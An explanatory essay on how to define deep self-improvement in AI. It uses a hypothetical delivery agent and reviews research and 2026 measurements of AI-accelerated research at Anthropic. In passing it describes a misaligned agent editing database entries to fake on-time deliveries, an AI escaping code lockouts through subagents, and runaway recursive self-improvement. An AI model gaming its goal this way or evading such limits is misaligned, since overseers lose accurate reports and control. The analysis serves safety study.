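# Defining deep self-improvement in AI by how well a system reaches its goals

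## What deep self-improvement means and why the definition matters

Deep self-improvement, in artificial intelligence, is a change a system makes to itself that substantially increases its ability to reach its goals. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that systems that modify themselves are moving from research prototypes into deployed products. The usual design combines a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, with a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Such a system can rewrite its own instructions, keep notes on what worked, write new tools or retrain its weights. Many of these changes achieve little and some do harm. The definition is meant to pick out the ones that substantially help the system reach its goals.

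In a hypothetical example, a courier firm schedules 1,000 deliveries a day with an AI agent, a program that takes actions toward a goal without step-by-step instruction. The agent assigns parcels to vans, picks routes and changes the plan when a van breaks down. Its goal is on-time delivery, and 60% of parcels now arrive on time. It can edit its own prompt, its stored notes and the code of its tools, and it can start a training run that adjusts its weights.

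Suppose the agent makes some change and more parcels arrive on time. Whether that was deep self-improvement depends on several words in the definition that ordinary usage leaves open:

- **Self.** The agent might train a replacement and hand the work over, or it might only suggest an edit that an engineer then writes.
- **Change.** *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents (2025)* objects to treating self-improvement as a single thing. Agents can change what they are able to represent, how they search, how information flows through them, how much computing power they have and how they choose among modifications. Renting a second server and inventing a better routing algorithm are very different acts.
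- **Substantially.** The threshold could lie anywhere between one extra punctual parcel a day and 400.
- **Ability.** This could mean the on-time rate on this firm's routes or skill at logistics in general.
- **Its goals.** The phrase assumes that the system has goals and that they stay put while the system changes. It is also silent on whether anyone else would approve of them.

### Goals, capability and takeoff

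A system's goal is what its behaviour aims at. The word implies nothing about consciousness or desire. In formal work a goal takes the shape of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gives the standard account, which he takes from economics. An agent has a utility function U and a set of beliefs, which it holds as probabilities P. For each action *a* open to it, the agent weighs the utility of every possible outcome *o* by how likely that outcome is, and it takes the action with the highest total:

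EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For the delivery agent, U can be the number of parcels that arrive on time. Say the motorway schedule has a 70% chance of delivering 640 parcels on time and a 30% chance of hitting a jam and delivering only 480. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 640 + 0.3 × 480 = 592. A schedule on back roads is certain to deliver 600 on time, so the agent takes the back roads. Language-model agents rarely contain an explicit formula like this, so an observer has to infer their goals from their behaviour.

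Goal-achievement is how well a system reaches the particular goal it has, which for the delivery agent is 60%. Capability is how well the system could do across many tasks or goals if someone directed it at them. The best-known measure of machine intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is one of capability, since it scores an agent over a wide range of environments. Goal-achievement and capability often rise together, but a delivery agent that learns to write legal contracts becomes more capable without delivering more parcels.

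A misaligned goal is one that differs from what the system's makers or users want. The courier firm wants parcels delivered by the promised time. If training had instead produced an agent whose goal was to have parcels marked "delivered on time" in the company database, the agent could achieve that goal perfectly by editing the entries. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and those who expect a fast one usually cite self-improvement as the reason.

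### Where the idea came from

In the oldest version of the idea, a machine designs better machines rather than modifying itself. Good (1966, often cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His standard for "better" was intelligence. He touched on the machine's goals only in saying that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

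A "seed AI" is a general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It would start with minimal intelligence and might eventually surpass the human level. *LessWrong's Seed AI*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His long paper on the subject appeared in a 2007 book, but in a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had written it in 2002 and that many of his opinions had since changed. The LessWrong entry also says the program grows smarter "within its original purpose", which assumes that the purpose survives all the rewriting.

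Steve Omohundro defined self-improvement in terms of a system's goals. In his talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) described a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself in order to improve itself. This definition is circular on its own because it leaves "improve" undefined, but he went on to count a change as an improvement, from the system's point of view, if it raises expected utility. For a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins, an improvement is any change that makes it win more games. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, then argued that goal-seeking systems in general would tend to improve themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already used a stricter version of this criterion in 2003 for his Gödel machine, a theoretical design which, as Ren and colleagues describe it, rewrites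 its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises expected utility.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three grades of self-changing software. The lowest is modification, in which a program rewrites its code but keeps the same underlying algorithm, as some computer viruses do to look different to a scanner. (Other writers use "self-modification" more broadly, for any change a system makes to its own code, weights, memory or tools, whether or not it helps. That meaning is more useful.) The second is improvement, as when an evolutionary algorithm tunes a program's parameters using a formula that scores each candidate. These gains come quickly and then level off. The third is recursive improvement, in which the system also improves its ability to improve itself, and may replace its original algorithm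 with a quite different one several times.

Two of Yampolskiy's cases show where he draws the line. A program that acquires more memory of the type it already has will run better but will be no better at improving itself, so he doesn't count this as recursive. He would count engineering a faster type of memory. In the other case, an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster, is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, about 24% in all, and soon stop improving. Each round's output does feed the next, but the process converges on a fixed point, which is the opposite of what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

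Yampolskiy is less definite about what makes one version better than another. For an algorithm with a single job, he accepts speed and error rates as measures. General-purpose software is harder to judge because a gain in one area may bring a loss in another, so he falls back on intelligence, which he would estimate with IQ tests adapted to machines. But he also asks what "self" could refer to in a program that has replaced most of its own code, and he describes such a program as trying to build a different system that is "better at achieving same goals". These two standards can conflict. A delivery agent that got better at scheduling but worse at everything else would count as improved by the second standard but not by the first.

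### Defining improvement by a goal

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, commits to the second standard. He writes A for the agent and R for its goal, and defines four processes:

- **Improving:** agent A becomes better at consistently reaching goal R.
- **Self-improving:** agent A changes itself to better reach its goal R.
- **Recursive self-improving:** agent A carries out several acts of self-improvement in a row, and later ones use the results of earlier ones.
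- **Meta-improving:** an agent's ability to improve itself increases. Turchin classes this as a particular case of recursive self-improvement.

The definition at the head of this section derives directly from Turchin's definition of self-improving, but differs in two ways. First, Turchin sets no minimum size for an improvement, so one more on-time parcel a year would count. Second, "changes itself to better reach its goal" can describe either an aim or a result. If it describes an aim, an agent that rewrites its route planner hoping to improve it, but makes it worse, still counts as self-improving. The working definition requires the agent's ability to reach its goal to increase.

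*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) also defines improvement relative to a measure. It treats an agent as a program *p*, a proposed update as another program *q*, and performance as a score J. The update is a strict improvement when J(*q*) > J(*p*). If J is the share of parcels that arrive on time and the present agent scores 0.60, any successor that scores higher is a strict improvement. Under a different J, the ranking may be reversed. J represents what people intend the agent to do, whereas Turchin's R belongs to the agent, so a misaligned agent could improve by R while getting worse by J. The paper also proves that, even with this exact definition, no automatic check that always finishes can approve every strict improvement and nothing else for programs in general.

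Turchin's distinction between self-improving and recursive self-improving systems matters because a system can get much better at its task without getting better at improving itself. If the delivery agent starts consulting live traffic data and its on-time rate climbs to 90%, it has improved itself a lot. But sending vans down emptier roads doesn't make it better at rewriting scheduling software, so the next improvement is no easier than the last. Coding agents are different, as *Hyperagents (2026)* points out in discussing the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones as starting points for more. That system can get better at improving itself because editing its own code is a coding task, and its tests reward coding. However, its makers fixed by hand the step that generates instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents*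 opens that step to modification as well, which is a fairly literal case of what Turchin calls meta-improvement. Yampolskiy could still call recursive self-improvement purely theoretical in 2015, but by 2026 researchers were building limited versions.

Turchin's scheme is still awkward when an agent upgrades its improvement mechanism only once. That upgrade is meta-improvement by his wording, but his recursive process needs several. It seems better to reserve "recursive" for self-improvement in which earlier gains make later gains easier or larger. Upgrading a mechanism that the agent never uses again would then not qualify.

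### What "deep" refers to

The word "deep" in "deep self-improvement" has at least three natural readings. In the working definition, it refers to the size of the effect, so a change is deep if it makes the system substantially better at reaching its goal.

Engineers more often define depth by which part of the system changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, ranks self-improvement from shallow to deep on this basis. At the shallow end, an agent selects or combines skills it already has, and the effect lasts for one session. Further along, it writes new skills into a permanent library or edits its own prompt. At the deep end, it updates its weights or redesigns its own architecture. The textbook's risk ratings rise with depth, from low to very high, which is a good reason to keep using the engineering definition. Changes to the weights are much harder to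 inspect than a stored skill, which a reviewer can read and delete.

Omohundro applied "deep" to a system's knowledge of itself. In a November 2007 talk, he described a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour "at a very deep level". Such a system would have models of its own program, its programming language, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with, and would use them to reason about possible changes before making any. He told a Stanford audience that autumn that no such system yet existed.

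The delivery agent shows how far these readings can come apart. The figures in the table are invented.

| Change the agent makes to itself | On-time rate | Part changed | Self-understanding involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries many wordings of its prompt and keeps one that makes it check live traffic | 60% to 90% | Prompt (intermediate) | Almost none |
| Retrains its weights on last year's routes | 60% to 61% | Weights (deep) | Almost none |
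| Models its own planning code in detail and proves that a shorter version gives identical schedules | 60% to 60% | Tool code (intermediate) | A great deal |

Only the prompt edit could count as deep under the working definition, even though the retraining changes a deeper part of the system and the proof takes far more self-understanding. There is some evidence that, in practice, large effects tend to come from changes to deep components. *SIA (2026)*, a paper on a system that updates both its scaffold and its weights, reports that scaffold edits mostly improve software engineering, such as how the agent parses answers or retries failed steps. They rarely produce specialist reasoning that the underlying model could not have managed under any prompt. Still, how much a change matters depends on the bottleneck. Fixing poor engineering can help a great deal when that is what holds a system back,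 as with the delivery agent, which was failing because it never looked at the traffic.

Self-understanding is an even weaker guide. Evolutionary algorithms find improvements by running candidates against each other, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps whatever passes its tests. Neither method depends on the detailed self-models that Omohundro described. Understanding may well make the search for improvements more efficient or safer, but it is one cause of deep self-improvement and should not be part of the definition.

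### Why the choice of definition matters

Most published definitions in this area do not mention goals. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects passages from 28 publications, beginning with Good and ending in June 2026. The earlier ones are largely about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Economists and forecasters tend to use economic growth instead. Tom Davidson called growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year, while William Nordhaus set his threshold for a "singularity" at 20%. Many of the recent entries are about automating research. Davidson and Tom Houlden describe AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Marina Favaro and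 Jack Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that the field had not yet reached that point.

None of the quoted passages mentions the system's goals. Omohundro comes closest when he remarks that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. Goal-based definitions do exist, including Yampolskiy's and Turchin's, which the catalogue leaves out, but they are rarer than the others. There are sensible reasons for this, such as that economic forecasters need a quantity statisticians can track, and nobody publishes annual data on how well AI systems reach their own goals.

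Confusion arises when an argument switches between these quantities without saying so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) summarises and then disputes the standard argument for catastrophe through self-improvement. According to this argument, an AI that could improve itself would do so, because improved capabilities are useful for achieving essentially any goal. The improved AI could then improve itself further, and so on until nobody could control the result. This argument uses "improve" in three senses. The AI changes itself to reach its goals better, the change makes it more capable in general, and its skill at improving AI systems in particular keeps the process going.

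A single change might produce all three, and for an AI that works on AI research it quite plausibly would. The delivery agent that went from 60% to 90% by looking at the traffic achieved only the first. It is a strong candidate for deep self-improvement under the working definition, but its improvement doesn't lead to an explosion of any kind. An AI company might use each generation of research tools to build the next one faster, even though none of its systems changed itself or came closer to a goal of its own. A looser definition that Clark gave in the same month, which Cunningham also quotes, counts a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI labs as recursive self-improvement. That definition could include the company but would exclude the delivery agent.

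## Deciding what the system is: a program, its successor or a whole laboratory

An AI company can use each model to build the next one faster, but whether this counts as self-improvement depends on how we define the system. On the narrowest definition, the system is a single program that edits its own code or weights. Broader definitions might add the successor that the program builds, then the tools and hardware it acquires, and finally a whole laboratory where people and AI build the next model together. The broader definitions include the cases that matter most in practice, but they make it harder to say what the "self" is and whose goal the changes serve.

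### A program that edits itself

Hardly anyone would deny the word "self" to a program that rewrites part of its own code and carries on running. Ren and colleagues give this case an exact form. They write an agent at time *t* as a pair:

A(*t*) = (θ(*t*), Σ(*t*))

Here θ stands for the language model's weights and Σ for its scaffold. Whatever is in the pair belongs to the agent. The conversation so far, or a half-finished plan, does not belong to it, because the agent typically discards these when the task ends. Self-improvement is then an update of the pair:

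A(*t*+1) = U(A(1…*t*), E(π; Σ(*t*), C(*t*)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The agent works in some context C, such as a day's deliveries, and chooses actions according to its policy π, which its weights and scaffold together produce. E is the run, which yields a learning signal such as a list of late parcels or a criticism of the agent's own prompt. The operator U uses that signal, along with the agent's present and earlier versions, to make a lasting change. Ren and colleagues call this operator "self-induced" because the signal comes from the agent's own activity.

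Suppose the delivery agent sees on Monday that parcels routed over a bridge arrive late, and stores a note to avoid the bridge on market days. The note changes the agent's memory, so Tuesday's agent is A(*t*+1), and the agent made the change itself. The formula also covers a less obvious case, in which the agent only generates the data and an outside optimisation procedure uses them to adjust the weights. Engineers may have written that procedure and may decide when to run it and whether to keep the result. In such an update, "self" refers only to the source of the data, though the word suggests a larger role.

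Ren and colleagues judge older programs more strictly. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 changed its play in response to its results, but they class it as an advanced learning system and not a fully self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. It is hard to see why a modern agent should qualify if a fixed outside optimiser adjusts its weights. A program can also edit itself but still rely on a person to judge the edits. Ren and colleagues recall the criticism that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules, owed much of its success to its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

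Neither equation contains a term for a goal or a gain. If the delivery agent stored a mistaken note and its on-time rate fell from 60% to 50%, the update would still fit the formula. The formalism helps decide what belongs to the agent and where a change came from, but the working definition has to supply the goal and the gain.

Repeated editing raises Yampolskiy's question of what "self" refers to once a program has replaced most of its code. He half-seriously suggests keeping the initials RSI but having them stand for "recursive source-code improvement", which would avoid the question. He also describes such a program as building a different system for the same goals, which is more useful because it connects the versions by their shared goals.

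Looking for a piece of code that never changes won't work as a general way to identify the system, because every component of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is open to modification, including the theorem prover that approves the modifications. Yampolskiy also asks whether the encoded goals and the module that checks modifications must survive every rewrite, as some stretches of DNA have survived almost unaltered across many species. Where they must, the "self" could be whatever carries those parts. It is better to identify the system by its goal, although changes that cause goal drift remain a difficulty.

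### A program that builds its successor

If a shared goal makes two versions the same system, it matters little whether the new version overwrites the old one or runs beside it. In ordinary software, this is often just a choice about how to manage files. An agent that improves its route planner might write a new file, test it and restart with the new file in place. It would be odd to count this as self-improvement only if the agent then deleted the old file instead of archiving it.

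Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, warned in *Self-improvement without self-modification* that locking an AI out of its own code does not stop it from improving. The AI can create a subagent and transfer its resources and abilities to it, or leave itself unchanged and alter the processes around it until the whole arrangement works better. A definition that covered only self-editing would miss both routes, and so would a safety rule based on that definition.

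A system that builds a better successor does not always improve itself. For example, the delivery agent might write a new scheduling program that a courier in another city buys and uses to deliver 75% of its parcels on time, while the agent's own firm still manages 60%. The agent has made a product but is no closer to its own goal. If the new program instead takes over the work at the agent's firm and the rate there rises to 75%, that is a reasonable case of self-improvement by replacement. So a successor should count only if it takes over the older system's work and serves that system's goal better.

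Few AI systems today build their successors alone. Suppose the firm's engineers would have produced a replacement that reached 72% by themselves, and with the agent's help they produced one that reaches 75%. The natural way to credit the agent is to compare this result with what would have happened without it, which makes its contribution three of the fifteen percentage points gained. We can stipulate the 72% in an invented example, but in a real laboratory nobody observes what would have happened without AI, and much of the disagreement about the evidence below is over how to estimate it.

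### Added tools and hardware

Added resources are hard to classify, as Yampolskiy's example of a program that buys more memory shows. He rules out only *recursive* self-improvement, which leaves open whether the purchase is ordinary self-improvement. The program runs better afterwards, and it may have arranged the purchase.

There is a case for including hardware and tools in the system. A language model can't run without hardware. Tools are even more closely tied to the agent. Ren and colleagues count them as part of the scaffold, so writing a new tool changes the agent just as rewriting its prompt does. If the delivery agent writes itself a program that predicts traffic, it would be unreasonable to say the agent hasn't improved just because the program is in a separate file.

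But a boundary that includes everything useful to the agent is too broad. If a second server counts as part of the agent, twenty more vans could count too. An agent that persuaded the firm to buy them might raise the on-time rate from 60% to 80% without scheduling any better. By the same reasoning, any success in obtaining money or staff would be self-improvement, and the term would no longer describe anything specific to the system itself.

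A workable compromise is to compare how many parcels the old and new versions deliver on time when both have the same outside resources, such as vans and computing budget. The traffic program counts as an improvement because the new agent does better with it on the old fleet. The extra vans do not count, and neither does the second server if the old version would gain just as much from it.

Yampolskiy's other example is engineering a faster type of memory, and the test gives the right answer on it only if the budget is in money. The new version then has better hardware for the same money because of the system's own design work, so the gain counts. If the budget is instead a fixed number of identical memory units, the improvement disappears, so anyone applying the test has to say what they are holding fixed. They also shouldn't take a failed test as reassurance, because an AI that acquired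 a million servers could be far more dangerous than one that tidied up its code, whether or not the servers were part of its "self".

### A laboratory of people and AI

The broadest definition of the system includes a whole organisation in which researchers use AI systems to build better ones. Yampolskiy discusses this as a hybrid of a program and a human scientist. He thinks such teams would very likely have an advantage in designing AI, and calls the process "indirect" recursive improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes all the modifications itself. But he concludes that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" in the hybrid case, because the scientists themselves don't change.

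Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), gave the same kind of process much more importance. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, running experiments and testing results, and developers can automate these piece by piece. AI progress could then speed up enormously without any agent that transforms itself. The whole enterprise improves, though each component can stay fixed until someone replaces it. If Drexler is right, a definition confined to self-editing programs could leave out the most likely route to very rapid progress.

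The best reason for treating the laboratory as the system is that its output feeds back into its own work, unlike a courier firm's. The drawback is that "self-improvement" then describes a great many organisations. A chipmaker that designs its next processor on computers containing its last one has the same loop, and few people would call the chipmaker a self-improving computer. The laboratory also contains hundreds of people who choose projects, hire colleagues and buy hardware, so a faster laboratory doesn't show that any AI in it has improved itself. How much that matters depends on how large a part the AI plays, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about this.

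Most of it concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 Anthropic essay in which Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement, reports several of the company's internal measurements.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase, May 2026 | Over 80% | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
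| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
| Staff estimates of their output with AI against without it, from 130 research employees in March 2026 | Median of about 4 times | Self-reported; Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speed-up that Claude achieves on code for training a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how much slack the starting code leaves |
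| How often Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher had taken, at 129 points in real sessions | 51% for the best model of November 2025, 64% for that of April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The measurement of next steps comes closest to testing research judgement. Anthropic showed its models the work up to the detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often improve on a researcher's bad decision but seldom on a good one, which makes it useful to researchers but not yet able to replace them.

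Anthropic also described a research project that Claude-based agents ran from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all their experiments and closed 97% in a cumulative 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

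In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models rated the work. Rating errors are unlikely to account for all of such a steep rise, but the 26% itself depends a good deal on what the raters took "led" to mean. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. A laboratory could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster if its people then waited for results or spent their days checking them. Anthropic had already reported a similar problem in June, when human review of code had become a bottleneck.

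### METR's assessment

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could examine, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

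METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement behind this conclusion uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

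The estimate depends on which models are included. Much of the recent rise comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. The figure is 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

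The figure could be too high or too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline years might have been unusually slow. The figure could also underestimate future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

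METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees put their productivity with the best internal model at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

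Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he called the details commercially sensitive and a possible "road map" for others. METR's judgement is still valuable, because it takes no payment for its assessments and was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already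 crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even so, readers have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust, whereas the doubling is at least based on a published index.

### Whether compute explains the speed-up

METR said it was confident that faster growth in *training* compute, the computing used to produce a model, was not the cause. This weakens the obvious rival explanation, that Anthropic had more computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supported METR's view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders tended to assume.

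Laboratories also use compute for trying out ideas, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is where the missing explanation lies. Researchers without computers can't find out which of their ideas work, and computers without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress depends on both:

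progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes the researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to keep up with them. In a simplified case, AI doubles the effective labour, the company doubles its R&D compute to match, and progress doubles. With the extra labour alone, progress would have risen by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI labour on its own accounts for less than half of the added speed. Tadepalli's own calculation also puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

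Kaplan's statement doesn't answer this objection. He was writing about what goes into the finished models, and in the same piece he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One could reply to Tadepalli that if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth having, then AI caused that part of the speed-up too. That is a fair claim about causes, but it doesn't help to show self-improvement. Buying compute is the same kind of change as Yampolskiy's extra memory, on a far larger scale, and its effect disappears when the old and new arrangements are compared with the same resources. The doubling still stands, but less of it could count as the system getting better.

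It also affects how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this from the doubling in the rate of capability growth. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms that use it better. If software alone has doubled the growth rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

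Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, notes that this fits the employees' own estimate of 12. But the squaring assumes that compute for experiments has not sped up. If it rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli proposes, the same simple model requires only a two- or threefold speed-up in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from the code figures, but does not equate eight times as much code with eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming that each line is as good as it used to be, Kwa finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output on every model considered, though others at METR disagree. A laboratory can therefore have a tenfold speed-up of researchers and a twofold speed-up of capability in the same month, so either figure is ambiguous unless it is clear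 which quantity it measures.

### Weak and strong recursion

The debate over METR's findings produced two useful terms. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when engineers use software to write software. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out its successor's development on its own. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology and can be very powerful, but as far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never happened.

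Jack Clark makes nearly the same division within recursive self-improvement. He calls his looser definition, the compounding speed-up at AI labs, "prosaic" and the one that requires full autonomy "maximalist". The evidence from Anthropic supports the prosaic version quite well, at least if the speed-up keeps compounding, but gives little support to the maximalist one. METR measured progress on *well-specified* tasks, and people currently do most of the specifying. In the June essay, Anthropic also described large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in engineering as well as research.

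AI companies use different standards, and even a single company may use more than one. The standard in Anthropic's essay is full autonomy, but the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that doesn't require it. Cotra summarises this threshold as capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI and not because of more compute or other inputs. In papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as indicating that it already had. OpenAI aims to have a model by March 2028 that can do the work of an AI researcher and advance both deep learning and alignment, The Indian Express reports. A headline that one of these companies has "reached self-improvement" could refer to any of these three standards.

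### Whose goal the faster research serves

None of these standards or measurements refers to a goal of the system's own. Lines of code, staff surveys and the share of research that Claude leads measure how the work gets done and how fast, and AECI measures capability. To find deep self-improvement here, one has to identify which system had a goal and show that a change to that system helped it reach the goal substantially better.

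Claude fits badly as the system in this definition, although it is the natural candidate. When a Claude model makes a training program run 52 times as fast, it does very well at the goal someone gave it by changing the program, while the model itself stays the same. If such work later contributes to a new Claude model, the older model has helped to build a successor, which may well take over its work. Nobody has measured whether the successor is better at reaching the older model's goals. It very likely is better at narrow goals, such as making code run fast, but the published figures don't cover any broader aims a model's behaviour might show.

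The company fits better. If Anthropic's goal is to produce more capable models, it has changed how it works and now reaches that goal about twice as fast, which is a plausible case of deep self-improvement. But it is not clear that this is the right goal to attribute to it. In September 2026, while METR's staff were still working there, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to KSL. Judged by that appeal, the acceleration was moving the company away from its goal. If one infers the goal from the company's behaviour, as one has to with most AI systems, the acceleration looks more like success. An organisation has many goals, some of which conflict, so whether this counts as self-improvement depends on which goal the observer picks.

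It seems best to draw the boundary around the AI system, any successor that takes over its work and the tools it makes for itself, and to leave out resources that somebody else adds. On this view, Anthropic's speed-up is real and important, but it is the speed-up of a laboratory, and "weak recursion" or "faster AI research" describes it more accurately than "self-improvement". This would change if AI systems came to choose the research goals, run the work and decide which successor to keep, with people no longer directing any of it. The laboratory would then be a program that builds its successor, and the relevant goal would be the program's.

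## Choosing between goal-achievement and capability

Once we have decided which system is changing, we must decide what it has to get better at. The index behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up measures capability across many tasks, whereas the working definition of deep self-improvement uses goal-achievement, or how well the system reaches its own goal. The two are similar enough that people often use one as a proxy for the other. They diverge when a system gains skills its goal doesn't require, or when it gets better at its goal by specialising.

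### A sum over every environment

The best-known formal measure of capability is in effect an average of goal-achievement over a vast number of goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed various experts' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To formalize this, they needed a way to give the agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would only work for agents that understand language, so they chose reward, which is also how people train animals.

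At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The goal is whatever earns the reward, so every environment in this framework has a goal.

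The agent's overall score, its "universal intelligence", is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, written as a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
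- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 20-bit environment a weight of about one in a million.
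- Υ(π) is the resulting score.

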